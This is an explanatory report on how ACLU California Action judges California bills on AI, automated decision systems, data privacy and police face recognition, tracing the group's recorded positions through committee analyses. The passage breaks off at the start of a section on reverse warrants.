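# How ACLU California Action judges bills on AI and algorithms

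## What ACLU California Action is and how it takes a position on a bill

ACLU California Action lobbies the California legislature for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a national civil rights organisation that works through regional affiliates. The three in California, the ACLU of Northern California, the ACLU of Southern California and the ACLU of San Diego & Imperial Counties, jointly formed ACLU California Action. Its website divides its work into eight fields, including policing, immigration and voting, and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and algorithms come under "Technology & Civil Liberties". Staff ask how these bills would affect people's civil liberties and civil rights, as they do with any other bill.

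### The organisation and its legal form

The three affiliates have shared a legislative office since the mid-1960s, according to the ACLU of Northern California's web page *ACLU California Action*. They wanted to speak with one voice in Sacramento. The separate corporation came later, and records from 2015 carry the older name "ACLU of California".

The corporation is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the federal tax code. It may lobby for its cause without limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Donors to an ordinary charity, under section 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts, but the charity may lobby only as a minor part of its work. Federal law also lets a 501(c)(4) do some election campaigning, provided this is not its main activity. The ACLU does not endorse, oppose or give money to candidates.

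The three parent affiliates still publish reports and bring lawsuits under their own names, and the national ACLU has its own views on AI. A paper from the ACLU of Northern California shows how that affiliate reasons, but it does not commit ACLU California Action to a position on any bill.

### From the first draft to the governor's desk

A California bill must pass both houses, the Senate and the Assembly. In each house, one or more policy committees hear the bill, the appropriations committee looks at its cost, and then the full house votes. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. SB 1047 (SB for Senate bill, AB for Assembly bill), Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, reached the governor. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a timeline, shows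 twelve staff analyses between March and October, delivery to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September and a veto on 29 September.

An advocacy group can act at each of these stages, and a sponsor acts earliest. Becca Cramer, legislative coordinator at the ACLU of California in 2015, said that a sponsor usually helps draft the bill with other groups and the legislator who carries it. The sponsor then meets legislators, testifies, recruits other supporters and writes the fact sheets. The ACLU of California sponsored 16 bills that year. One of them, SB 178, concerned technology and required police to get a warrant before obtaining people's emails, messages and other sensitive digital information.

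ACLU California Action monitors hundreds of proposals a year but rarely sponsors a bill. For most bills on which it takes a side, it states its position in letters and at hearings. Hearings leave little time for argument. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing on SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, shows that the chair allowed two witnesses a side and two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Senator Thomas Umberg, who set the same rules at another hearing transcribed by CalMatters, called this "me, too testimony". The group's reasoning is therefore mostly in its letters, which committee staff read and sometimes quote.

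Letters and testimony often ask for changes. At the July 2025 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce said it opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. The Chamber wanted the bill to be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and was "heavily concerned" about mandatory audits. By September, amendments had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept the size test but raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and the Chamber kept its position.

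After both houses pass a bill, groups write to the governor to ask for a signature or a veto. The Computer & Communications Industry Association led an industry coalition that asked the governor to veto AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots (CCIA, 2025).

### The kinds of position

| Position | What the group tells the legislature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | It helped to write the bill and will campaign for it | Encode Justice on SB 1047 and SB 53 |
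| Support | It wants the bill to pass | Anthropic on SB 53 |
| Support if amended | It will support the bill once the author makes changes that it names | Electronic Frontier Foundation on SB 1047 |
| Oppose unless amended | It opposes the bill now and will stop if the author makes changes that it names | California Chamber of Commerce on SB 53 |
| Oppose | It wants the bill to fail | Chamber of Progress on SB 1047 and SB 53 |
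| Neutral | It has decided neither to support nor to oppose, often after amendments | None on the lists for either bill |
| No recorded position | Nothing: its name is not on the list for that version | Future of Life Institute on SB 1047 in June 2024 |

The labels simplify the views they represent. At the SB 53 hearing, a representative of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said his organisation loved CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the bill, but opposed the rest. The list shows the group only as opposed.

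### What a committee analysis can prove

Before each hearing, the committee's staff write an analysis that summarises the bill, discusses the arguments, often quotes letters from both sides, and ends with a list of registered supporters and opponents. These analyses are the best routine evidence of each organisation's position. If ACLU California Action is listed under "Oppose", it opposed that version of the bill, and if the staff quote its letter, the analysis also includes a reason in the organisation's own words.

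Evidence of a position applies only to one version of a bill on one date. Legislators amend bills up to the last week of the session, and advocates' positions lag behind the changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

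A group's absence from a list is much weaker evidence of its position than its presence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported SB 1047 in April 2024, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted its letter at some length. Eleven weeks later its name was missing from the Assembly list, with no explanation, but that is not a good reason to think it had become neutral. The lists for SB 1047 and SB 53 have no heading for neutral groups, so they don't distinguish a group that studied the bill and chose neutrality from one that never read it.

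Counting names can also mislead. The SB 53 list has 56 entries in support, including "Encode", "Encode Ai Corporation" and "Encode Justice". The 56 don't include the Abundance Network, whose representative spoke for the bill in July.

### The general framework

ACLU California Action has stated its general view of algorithms only briefly in its own name. In its *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025), a joint letter of 19 February 2025 to the state's privacy regulator, it wrote that technology can make life better "if it is built carefully and used thoughtfully", and that algorithmic systems can also magnify threats to rights, health and safety. The fuller framework comes from the ACLU of Northern California.

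ACLU California Action starts from existing law. The ACLU of Northern California's *How Policymakers Can Make Sure AI Protects Civil Rights* calls on policymakers to fully enforce existing constitutional and statutory law where AI is involved, and to pass new laws. These should ban AI-powered mass surveillance, stop companies from building AI on people's personal information in ways that violate their privacy, and make every use of AI transparent and accountable to the public. On this view, a landlord who turns away tenants because of a protected characteristic is already breaking the law, whether or not software made the choice. A new statute has to add something, such as a way for tenants to learn of the discrimination.

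The next question is whether to use AI at all. The ACLU of Northern California's *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for the People* (2024) puts this question to companies and policymakers. The question also shaped the ACLU's response to Newsom's order on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Newsom signed the order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), on 6 September 2023. It told state agencies to list their high-risk uses of the technology, follow new purchasing guidelines and consider pilot projects by July 2024. It also called for guidelines on how a tool might affect vulnerable communities, to help agencies decide "whether and how" to use it.

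According to the affiliate's own summary, the ACLU asked for more than guidelines in its comment on the order. It proposed that agencies use evidence to assess whether each AI project's risks outweigh its benefits, make the decision openly, and answer for it to the people most affected. It also said that AI should never make high-stakes decisions in policing, criminal justice or immigration. The summary credits the comment to "ACLU California" and gives no date or individual authors, so it is weaker evidence of the lobbying organisation's own view than a signed letter would be.

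Under the comment's approach, some uses are unacceptable however large their benefits, and all others require weighing benefits against harms. But the summary gives no threshold for this weighing, and no way to compare, for example, a faster benefits office with a given number of wrong refusals.

A longer guide from the same affiliate shows what counts as evidence. Matt Cagle, Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch wrote the ACLU of Northern California's *Seeing Through Surveillance*, whose third edition appeared in July 2024; the first, with a model law, dates from 2014. It concerns surveillance by police and other public bodies, and the affiliate also offers it to policymakers for scrutinising new AI systems. The guide puts three groups of questions to a city council or similar body:

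- Has the whole community helped to define the problem and the possible remedies?
- Do the decision-makers know all the costs and risks, including who is most likely to suffer harm?
- Do they have all the information they need, including on alternatives that do without surveillance?

The agency that wants the system must provide an impact report well before any public hearing. The report describes the technology, the data it collects, and its purpose, and includes evidence that the system achieves that purpose, such as results from comparable places. It lists where the system will operate, with crime statistics for those places. It also covers the likely harm to civil rights, the planned safeguards, the full cost including staff and upkeep, and the alternatives. The agency bears the burden of proof and cannot meet it with a vendor's claims.

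Cagle and his co-authors apply the test to software that predicts crime. They cite an investigation that examined 23,631 predictions by one such product, Geolitica, and found a success rate as low as 0.1% for some types of crime. They offer street lighting as an alternative to surveillance cameras, citing a controlled study of New York public housing in which better lighting cut serious outdoor crime at night by 36%. Both findings are the sort of evidence the guide demands of others. Its case for gun buybacks is weaker. It reports that one event in Santa Rosa collected more than 400 firearms, but that count doesn't show whether shootings fell, so a council applying the guide's own standard would need more evidence.

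### Two bills on catastrophic risk

The framework deals with systems used on people, such as those that score them, film them or make decisions about their benefits. SB 1047 and SB 53 focus instead on the AI model itself and on very large-scale harm.

As it stood in June 2024, SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In the April version, that meant harm on the scale of mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither ACLU California Action nor any other ACLU body appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of positions for the 2 April 2024 hearing,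 or in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list for 18 June. The June list includes two groups that work on privacy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, under "support if amended".

SB 1047 was about catastrophes, but it also raised a privacy question that a civil liberties group could judge, so the bill's subject does not explain the absence. The bill would have made the operators of large computing clusters collect the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The operators would also have had to log the customer's IP addresses and give records to the state on request.

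SB 53 was much narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the bill protects employee whistleblowers. Transparency is one of the ACLU's demands, but SB 53 exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law. The bill became law in 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Courthouse News reports that Newsom's office has since cited the act as a basis for a further order on AI companies that seek state business.

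The list that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published for its hearing of 11 September 2025 does not include ACLU California Action under any heading. No one spoke for the ACLU when the committee called for supporters and opponents of SB 53 on 16 July. The entry for both bills is therefore "no recorded position". The SB 1047 entry is based on two of the twelve analyses, and any letter that arrived in August 2024, when the bill was nearing its final votes, would appear only in the later analyses.

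## Discrimination, notice and appeal when software makes decisions

Between 2023 and 2026, California legislators took up five bills on automated decision systems (ADS), software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace human judgement about people. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018 cover many kinds of decision, while Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 and SB 947 cover employment. Unlike the bills on catastrophic risk, these five address central concerns of the ACLU's framework, but ACLU California Action's only clearly recorded position on them is its opposition to AB 2930.

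### How a system comes to discriminate

Most automated decision systems (ADS) learn from past cases and repeat whatever was wrong with them. By 2015 Amazon had found that its experimental hiring tool was screening out women because it had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 22 April, gives this example and many others. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopted a tool to predict which families social workers should investigate. Its training data covered only families who used public services such as Medicaid, so it singled out poorer families.

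Developers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. The designers of one health care algorithm wanted to find the patients at greatest risk, but had it predict costs as a stand-in, or proxy, for needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions. A postcode can also be a proxy for race, so deleting race from the data doesn't make an algorithm neutral.

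The effects can then compound. Barocas and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that a person who is denied one opportunity tends to look less qualified to the next predictive system. A tenant who can't rent near work may lose the job, and the next landlord's software will count the lost income against them.

Some systems predict badly for everyone. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, uses 137 data points but did no better than a forecast based on two, age and number of prior offences. A system like that could treat every group alike and still be useless, so it needs to be tested for accuracy as well as bias.

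### What each safeguard can catch

Testing can show that one group fails far more often than another, a pattern that is visible only in the results for many applicants and not in a single rejection. Through notice, people learn that software had a part in the decision, which they would otherwise have no reason to suspect. With an explanation, they learn which facts counted, and a right to correction lets them fix any that are false.

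Appeal is for cases where the facts are right but the conclusion is wrong. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers' safety, and the system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off. The footage was accurate, so there was nothing in it to correct, but drivers lost bonuses. However, each appeal helps only one person and leaves the system unchanged for everyone who doesn't appeal.

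### A rejected tenant under AB 1018

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt at a general law on ADS. AB 331 stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee in 2023, and AB 2930 ended on the Senate's inactive file in 2024, after being narrowed to cover only employment. The 10 April 2025 version of AB 1018 had the broadest protections for people affected by ADS decisions.

When a tenant applies for an apartment, the landlord may buy a score from a screening company. These companies combine credit reports with criminal records, eviction filings, medical debt and student loans, and return a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. The bill called the company that builds the system the developer and the landlord who uses it the deployer. It covered the score, but not background records alone or an ordinary consumer credit score.

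The screening company had to evaluate the system's accuracy at least once a year and record whether the system was likely to have a disparate impact, meaning a different effect on people who share a protected characteristic. If so, it had to record whether that impact was necessary and whether it had considered alternatives. An independent auditor would check that it had done this properly.

From 2027 the landlord then had to take these steps:

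- Before deciding, give the tenant written notice of the characteristics the system measures, where the data came from, what the output looks like and whether a person reviews it. The tenant must have a reasonable chance to opt out.
- Within 5 days of the decision, send a second notice.
- For 30 days, let the tenant correct wrong data or appeal.
- If the correction or appeal would change the outcome, put the decision right within another 30 days.

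If a tenant's score is low because of an eviction filing against someone else with the same name, the tenant can correct the record. If the filing is the tenant's own but the tenant won the case, the record is accurate and only an appeal will help. By then, though, someone else may have the flat. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised the same problem with jobs that had already been filled. Its staff replied that a deployer could refuse an appeal if it explained why, but the tenant would still not have the flat.

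A landlord whose system affected 6,000 or more people in three years also had to hire an independent auditor to check its actual results, first by 2030 and then every three years. A company with 2,000 applicants a year would just reach that number, but a landlord with a few dozen apartments would not, so its tenants would depend on the developer's own evaluation.

The bill required developers to document disparate impacts but did not forbid them. Penalties ran up to $25,000 per violation. Only public bodies, such as the Attorney General, local prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department, could sue under the bill, but the test results could help a tenant who sued under California's older Unruh Civil Rights Act. That act bars only intentional discrimination by businesses, and a known disparate impact can be evidence of intent.

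### What later versions removed

CalMatters' *AB 1018*, a page that collects the bill's texts and analyses, shows the protections shrinking over sixteen months. The opt-out was gone by late August 2025. Amendments that September exempted some generative AI and shortened the time for keeping records. On 21 August 2026 the Senate removed the bias assessments and the audits. It also dropped criminal justice, utilities, elections and other fields from the bill, and limited the second notice, correction and appeal to people with an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or much worse terms.

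The last version, of 28 August 2026, would have given the rejected tenant much weaker protection. The landlord could give the first notice through a general statement on its website. The landlord would have 30 days, instead of 5, to send the second notice, and the tenant would have to ask for most of the details. A landlord with 25 employees or fewer would not have to offer a correction or an appeal. Only the Attorney General could sue, and until 2030 would usually have to give the landlord 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

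These changes kept most of the remedies for individuals but removed the only one that addressed discrimination against groups. A tenant could still challenge a false eviction record, but the bill no longer required anyone to check whether the score rejected Black or disabled tenants more often. The supporters' letter, as quoted in the Senate's analysis of 30 August 2026, still praised the bill for requiring tests for discriminatory outcomes.

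The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. The last action CalMatters records is from 30 August 2026, when the Senate ordered the bill to third reading, the stage before a final vote. The session's deadline for passing bills was the next day, so the bill probably died without a final vote.

### Dismissal by software

McNerney's bills regulated employers' reliance on an ADS more directly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025) describes the version of 9 July 2025, which barred employers from relying primarily on an ADS to discipline or dismiss a worker. A human reviewer had to investigate and gather other evidence. The worker then had 30 days to appeal to someone who had not been involved in the decision and had the authority to overturn it. The employer had to respond within 14 business days and, if the worker won, give the job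 back within 21 more. SB 7 also banned some uses outright, such as inferring workers' protected characteristics or predicting their behaviour and beliefs. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025.

SB 947, the successor to SB 7, is weaker on both reliance and appeal. The version of 26 March 2026 bars employers from relying *solely* on an ADS to discipline or dismiss someone, whereas SB 7 barred them from relying *primarily* on one. Employers must still order an independent human investigation, and may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate. Workers get a notice after the decision and can ask for a year's worth of the data behind it. But the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists neither notice before use nor a right of appeal among the bill's provisions. Both bills set a $500 penalty per violation and, unlike AB 1018,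 let workers sue.

The two bills differ partly in timing. SB 947 relies on a check before the dismissal, and SB 7 added a second check afterwards. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee describes the case of Mr Diallo, a Los Angeles contractor whose former manager had failed to renew his contract in a new computer system. The system flagged him as an ex-employee, cut off his access and had him escorted out of the building. His new manager and the director could see it was a mistake but could do nothing about it, and finding the cause took three weeks. An investigation beforehand should have caught the error. Once he had been dismissed, Diallo needed a person with the power to reverse the decision, which SB 7 offered.

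A human reviewer may not correct a system's errors, however. In 2022 Toronto used an ADS to decide when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. The beaches stayed open on 64% of the unsafe days, and officials never overrode the system. SB 947's corroboration rule is meant to prevent such rubber-stamping by requiring the reviewer to find evidence as well as sign off.

By the hearing on 20 April 2026, SB 947 had passed the Senate's labour committee by 3 votes to 1. The analysis predates the governor's decisions on that year's bills by months, and it is unconfirmed whether Newsom signed SB 947.

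### Business objections and the replies

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AB 1018 covered every industry and many low-risk uses, and asked for an exemption for businesses with 100 employees or fewer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a start-up with a few employees can build a system that affects huge numbers of people, so the number of people affected is a better threshold. But it conceded that the bill's definitions arguably covered technology that poses little threat.

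State agencies had the same difficulty. The State Water Board feared that the bill would cover its Excel workbooks, and later versions exempted spreadsheets. The state prison department reported that it used no ADS, then listed several risk assessment tools it does use, including COMPAS. If a department can overlook COMPAS, a bill that relies on deployers to identify their own systems will miss some.

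The Chamber said there were too few auditors, that they would charge inflated fees, and that companies should assess themselves. The committee's staff agreed that audits are expensive, which is why smaller deployers were exempt, but noted that most proposals for governing AI call for independent evaluation. The largest cost estimates came from the public sector. The University of California's health system expected $42 million in one-off costs and about $24 million a year after that. The university was listed as an opponent, and the estimate included audits that the Senate later removed.

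The most specific objection was to appeals. Lenders said that reviewing a mortgage refusal by hand would require a kind of underwriting the industry has not regularly used for nearly three decades. The staff saw no reason notice and opt-out should be unworkable everywhere, but agreed that appeals were harder.

The Chamber also argued that people are biased, and that a company can trace and fix a software decision more easily than a manager's hunch. This is a serious point, and if it is right, it strengthens the case for testing, because traceable decisions help only if someone traces them. The Chamber wanted to leave that job to the companies.

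Google objected to how AB 2930 defined algorithmic discrimination. The bill at first defined it as "unjustified" different treatment or effects, which Google said would create one standard for software and another for people. Google asked for "unlawful" instead, starting from the same premise as the ACLU of Northern California, that existing civil rights law already applies to AI. Bauer-Kahan accepted the change in June 2024. AB 1018 later called for developers to provide only facts instead, such as whether a system's effects differ between groups, so that businesses would not have to write what amounted to a legal opinion on themselves.

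### Where ACLU California Action stood

| Bill | Date of the record | ACLU California Action |
|---|---|---|
| AB 331 | 2023 | Not established |
| AB 2930 | 16 April 2024 | No recorded position |
| AB 2930 | 2 July 2024 | Oppose |
| AB 1018 | 22 April, 29 August and 8 September 2025; 22 and 30 August 2026 | No recorded position |
| SB 7 | 16 July 2025 | Not on the support list |
| SB 947 | 20 April 2026 | Not established |

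The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024), the analysis for the April hearing, does not list ACLU California Action. Eleven weeks later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024) lists it as an opponent, along with Google, Verizon and many banks and insurers. The Senate analysis quotes Google's reasons at length but gives none for ACLU California Action, so it provides no basis for assuming that the two had any reasons in common.

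Amendments made in between suggest some possible reasons. They extended an exemption from the public records law, which had covered only trade secrets, to every impact assessment given to the state. They also widened an exemption for security software to include tools that detect "any illegal activity". The bill also set rules for ADS in parts of the criminal justice system, where the ACLU has said that AI should never make high-stakes decisions. A group with that view might not want a law that treats such uses as acceptable once tested.

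All of this is inference, and a later bill casts doubt on some of it. The April 2025 version of AB 1018 also covered sentencing and pretrial release and kept full assessments out of public records, yet ACLU California Action was not listed as an opponent, though the bill did require public summaries of the audits.

Other advocates concerned with civil rights were divided over AB 2930. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it at both hearings, and argued in April that a single set of standards could not suit so many kinds of decisions. Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates and the Greenlining Institute went from "support if amended" in April to support in July, after the same amendments.

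ACLU California Action is absent from all five lists for AB 1018. The later lists of supporters include California Civil Liberties Advocacy, which is a different organisation. None of the analyses of AB 2930 and AB 1018 in the table quotes a letter or reports a demand from ACLU California Action. Its closest statement in its own name is the joint letter of February 2025 to the state's privacy regulator, which was about that agency's regulations, not these bills.

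### Testing for bias while collecting less data

Two of the ACLU's aims, protecting privacy and detecting discrimination, conflict here. If a screening system scores 1,000 tenants from each of two ethnic groups and rejects 300 from one and 500 from the other, a landlord who never recorded ethnicity sees only that it rejected 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. Finding the disparity requires knowing or estimating each tenant's ethnic group.

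The April 2025 version of AB 1018 required auditors to document disparate impacts and deployers to minimise the personal information they collected, used, kept and shared. It did not require anyone to gather data beyond the ordinary course of business, and an auditor could pass a tenant's personal information to the developer only with the tenant's express consent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented testing and privacy as complementary principles and did not discuss a conflict between them.

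Judging from the text, many audits would probably have revealed little about characteristics that deployers don't record. The Unruh Act's list includes sexual orientation, medical condition and immigration status. A tenant without legal status has good reason to fear a landlord keeping a record of it, even to prove that the landlord is fair. Estimating the missing facts from names and addresses avoids asking, but the estimates are also sensitive, and SB 7 and SB 947 both prohibit employers from using an ADS to infer protected characteristics.

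An auditor could ease the problem by running a voluntary survey and keeping the answers from the landlord, or by testing the system on invented applicants who differ in only one respect. But the people with most to fear may not answer a survey, and tests on invented applicants show how the system treats particular inputs, not what happens to the real mix of people who apply. The records of these bills do not show which compromise, if any, ACLU California Action would accept.

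### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. If Congress barred state rules on AI, requirements for notice, testing and appeal like those in AB 1018 could become unenforceable. Civil rights laws that apply to all landlords and employers, whether or not they use software, might still apply, depending on how Congress worded the ban. If they did, a rejected tenant could still sue for discrimination but would be less likely to find out that it had happened. The last version of AB 1018 exempted any system to the extent that federal law preempts its regulation. The Chamber's coalition asked for a different kind of preemption, in which the state would bar cities and its own agencies from adding rules. The committee's staff saw some merit in a uniform standard, provided that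 it was strong enough.

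## Data privacy and the uses of AI it wants prohibited

Article I, section 1 of the California Constitution gives all people an inalienable right to pursue and obtain privacy. The ACLU's California affiliates apply this right to both companies and government, and to both building and using AI systems. They ask for safeguards on many uses of AI and want the state to ban others outright. ACLU California Action has opposed a bill that offered safeguards for a use of AI the group wanted banned.

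### Why the right covers companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies only to government. California voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972, and in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994) the California Supreme Court held that people can also enforce it against private organisations. A person who sues must show a serious invasion of privacy in circumstances where they could reasonably expect privacy, and the defendant can argue that a competing interest justifies the invasion. The athletes in *Hill* lost their challenge to drug testing, and the tests continued.

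The affiliates also have a practical reason, which is that police often use what companies collect or build. The ACLU of Northern California says corporations and police have worked together to track people for half a century, and that AI-powered surveillance has no place in a democracy, "no matter who controls it". *Privacy and Technology*, a list of the affiliate's work, includes a lawsuit on behalf of San Francisco tenants whose landlords made them accept AI-powered "smart home" systems.

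AI companies train their models partly on material they scrape, or copy automatically, from websites. The affiliate objects that companies often do this without people's knowledge or consent. It doesn't say when copying a public web page violates the right to privacy. Someone who posts a photo publicly can expect strangers to see it, but probably wouldn't expect a company to make it searchable by face.

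*Law enforcement agencies* (2024), a Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis, reports that Clearview AI took images from social networks and other sites without consent, and that the company claims to have more than 50 billion facial images. Two immigrants' rights groups sued it in California for violating residents' privacy. Clearview has argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects its data collection.

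In 2025, ACLU California Action joined four other groups in a statement against SB 690, which the Senate had just passed. The bill would amend a 1967 law that lets people sue companies for spying on them. The Consumer Federation of California's *Statement on California State Senate Advancing Dangerous Surveillance Bill* (2025) reports that the groups considered the bill a serious threat to the privacy and safety of millions of Californians. By August 2026, the bill was a compromise that removed the right to sue over "pen register" tracking, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026). A pen register records details such as the numbers a person dials, but not what anyone says. The 2025 statement doesn't show what ACLU California Action thought of the compromise.

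### The uses it would rule out

The ACLU California comment on Newsom's 2023 order proposed prohibitions within policing, criminal justice and immigration. According to the ACLU of Northern California, they cover:

- face recognition and other biometric surveillance, which identifies or tracks people by bodily features
- emotion detection
- predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it
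- "family policing", the affiliate's term for child welfare investigations
- other criminal justice systems that incorporate AI

Some of the reasons concern errors. In a 2018 ACLU test, Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of 25,000 arrest photos, and the errors disproportionately affected African-American and Latino members. A similar test a year later mismatched one in five California legislators, though better software could make both results out of date.

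Other objections would apply even if facial recognition were perfectly accurate. People may stay away from a protest, a mosque or an abortion clinic if police can identify everyone there, and a more accurate system makes this fear more reasonable. ACLU California Action also expects more face scans to lead to more unnecessary encounters with police, some of them fatal, "regardless of how accurate" the technology becomes.

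The affiliate calls emotion detection pseudoscience, which is an objection to its accuracy. Even an accurate system would raise a privacy objection, because it would let police learn feelings that a person had chosen not to reveal.

Predictive policing is harder to classify. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but police patrol one twice as often, they will record more crime there. Software trained on those records sends more patrols there, which produce more records. The ACLU of Northern California calls this a feedback loop. More data of the same kind would make the loop worse, though data from outside policing, such as surveys of victims, might help.

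The case for banning AI in family policing is weaker, and the affiliate's summary gives no separate reason for that ban. The Allegheny County tool, which singled out poorer families, does show one way such systems go wrong. Better data might resolve that objection, unlike the objections to face recognition.

### Bans and rules for face recognition

In a police face search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. Software compares it with photographs of known people and returns possible matches. California legislators have repeatedly tried to ban some of these uses or set rules for them.

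| Bill | Approach | Outcome | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2261 (2020) | Rules for use | Stalled in Assembly Appropriations | "ACLU of California" opposed |
| SB 1038 (2022) | Ban on use with police body cameras | Died on the Senate's inactive file | Not established |
| AB 642 (2023) | Lists of permitted and prohibited police uses | Stalled in Assembly Appropriations | Not established |
| AB 1034 (2023) | Ban on use with police body cameras | On the Senate's inactive file in July 2024 | Not established |
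| AB 1814 (2024) | Limit on arrests, searches and warrants based on a match | Died in Senate Appropriations | ACLU California Action opposed |

The two body-camera bills, SB 1038 and AB 1034, followed AB 1215, a 2019 law by Assemblymember Phil Ting that banned face recognition on police body cameras until 1 January 2023. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California welcomed its passage in a statement published by the ACLU of Southern California. His statement makes it likely that ACLU California Action supported the two later bills, but it isn't a recorded position of the group on either one.

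AB 2261 and AB 1034 would have treated the uses they did not ban differently. AB 1034 covered only body cameras and let people ask a court to stop violations. It left other face searches as they were, without approving them. AB 2261 set conditions under which face recognition could go ahead. According to the ACLU of Southern California's *All Legislation*, the reason for opposing AB 2261 was that it would lead to an expansion of "unchecked face surveillance".

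### Why it opposed the safeguards in AB 1814

Ting's AB 1814 barred police from arresting or searching anyone, and judges from issuing a warrant, solely on the basis of a face recognition match. Officers had to consider that a match could be wrong, and victims of a false arrest could win up to $25,000. ACLU California Action's *AB 1814 coalition letter* (2024), sent by 55 organisations on 5 June, opposed the bill and named no amendments that would end the opposition. The group's director of government affairs signed first. The Senate Judiciary Committee also listed the group as an opponent on 2 July.

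One objection was that police can easily use the match itself to get further evidence. Suppose the software picks out a man who looks like the robber. Police put his photo in a line-up, and a witness chooses him because of the same resemblance. The witness's choice adds little to the match, because the software had already selected the man for looking like the robber.

After the bill died, the group's legislative advocate wrote that nearly all known wrongful arrests involving face recognition had happened in places with the same rule (Cramer-Mowder, 2024, *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance*). One of those wrongly arrested was Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police held for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The prosecutor dropped the case a month later.

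The Senate committee's staff shared many of these doubts. They thought the US Constitution probably already required more than a match in most cases. A match plus a minor similarity to a witness's description might satisfy the bill. The bill also required no logs and no notice to the person arrested, who might therefore never learn that police had broken the rule.

Some of the opponents' claims about AB 1814 went further than its text supports. Cramer-Mowder wrote that the bill would have let police build face databases from state records such as driver's licence photos. The bill did define photo databases to include licence photos, but it also preserved existing laws that limit their use.

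### Weak rules or none

Ting argued that California had no rules on police face recognition after his earlier ban expired and couldn't go another year without protections. AB 1814 was a "modest step" that left cities free to pass their own bans. The California Police Chiefs Association supported it and credited face recognition with helping to rescue 15,000 children from trafficking in North America. It also cited murders and a kidnapping in which police had used the technology to identify suspects. These cases suggest that face recognition can be useful, though the association did not show how many would have gone unsolved without it.

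Cramer-Mowder replied that a weak law would do harm by turning a legal grey area into "open season". Ting compared AB 1814 with existing law, while ACLU California Action compared it with a ban. Which comparison is more appropriate depends on whether police and legislators would treat the bill as permission, and whether passing it would make a later ban less likely. Neither side had direct evidence on these questions.

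The proposed statewide bans had also stalled, so the defeat of AB 1814 left Californians with neither a statewide ban nor the bill's limited right to damages. Local bans have proved hard to enforce. San Francisco police repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run face searches for them, and the department faced no consequences from the city. A statewide ban would make such requests harder, but it would also need enforcement.

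Another possibility is stronger regulation, such as the Facial Recognition Act, a bill in Congress. It would require police to get a warrant before a search by showing probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony. The wrongful arrests happened under weaker rules, so they don't show that this approach would fail. But ACLU California Action's objections to databases would still apply, because other states or immigration agencies could seek access to them. Tsukayama (2024) wrote in *Weak “Guardrails” on Police Face Recognition Use Make Things Worse* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU California Action both support a ban on government use of face recognition.

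### Reverse warrants and AB 793

Police use a reverse warrant to find people connected with a place or a search term, whereas an ordinary warrant for digital records covers the data of someone they already suspect. They can use a geofence warrant to find out from a company which phones were in an area during a set period, or a keyword warrant to find out who searched for a particular term.

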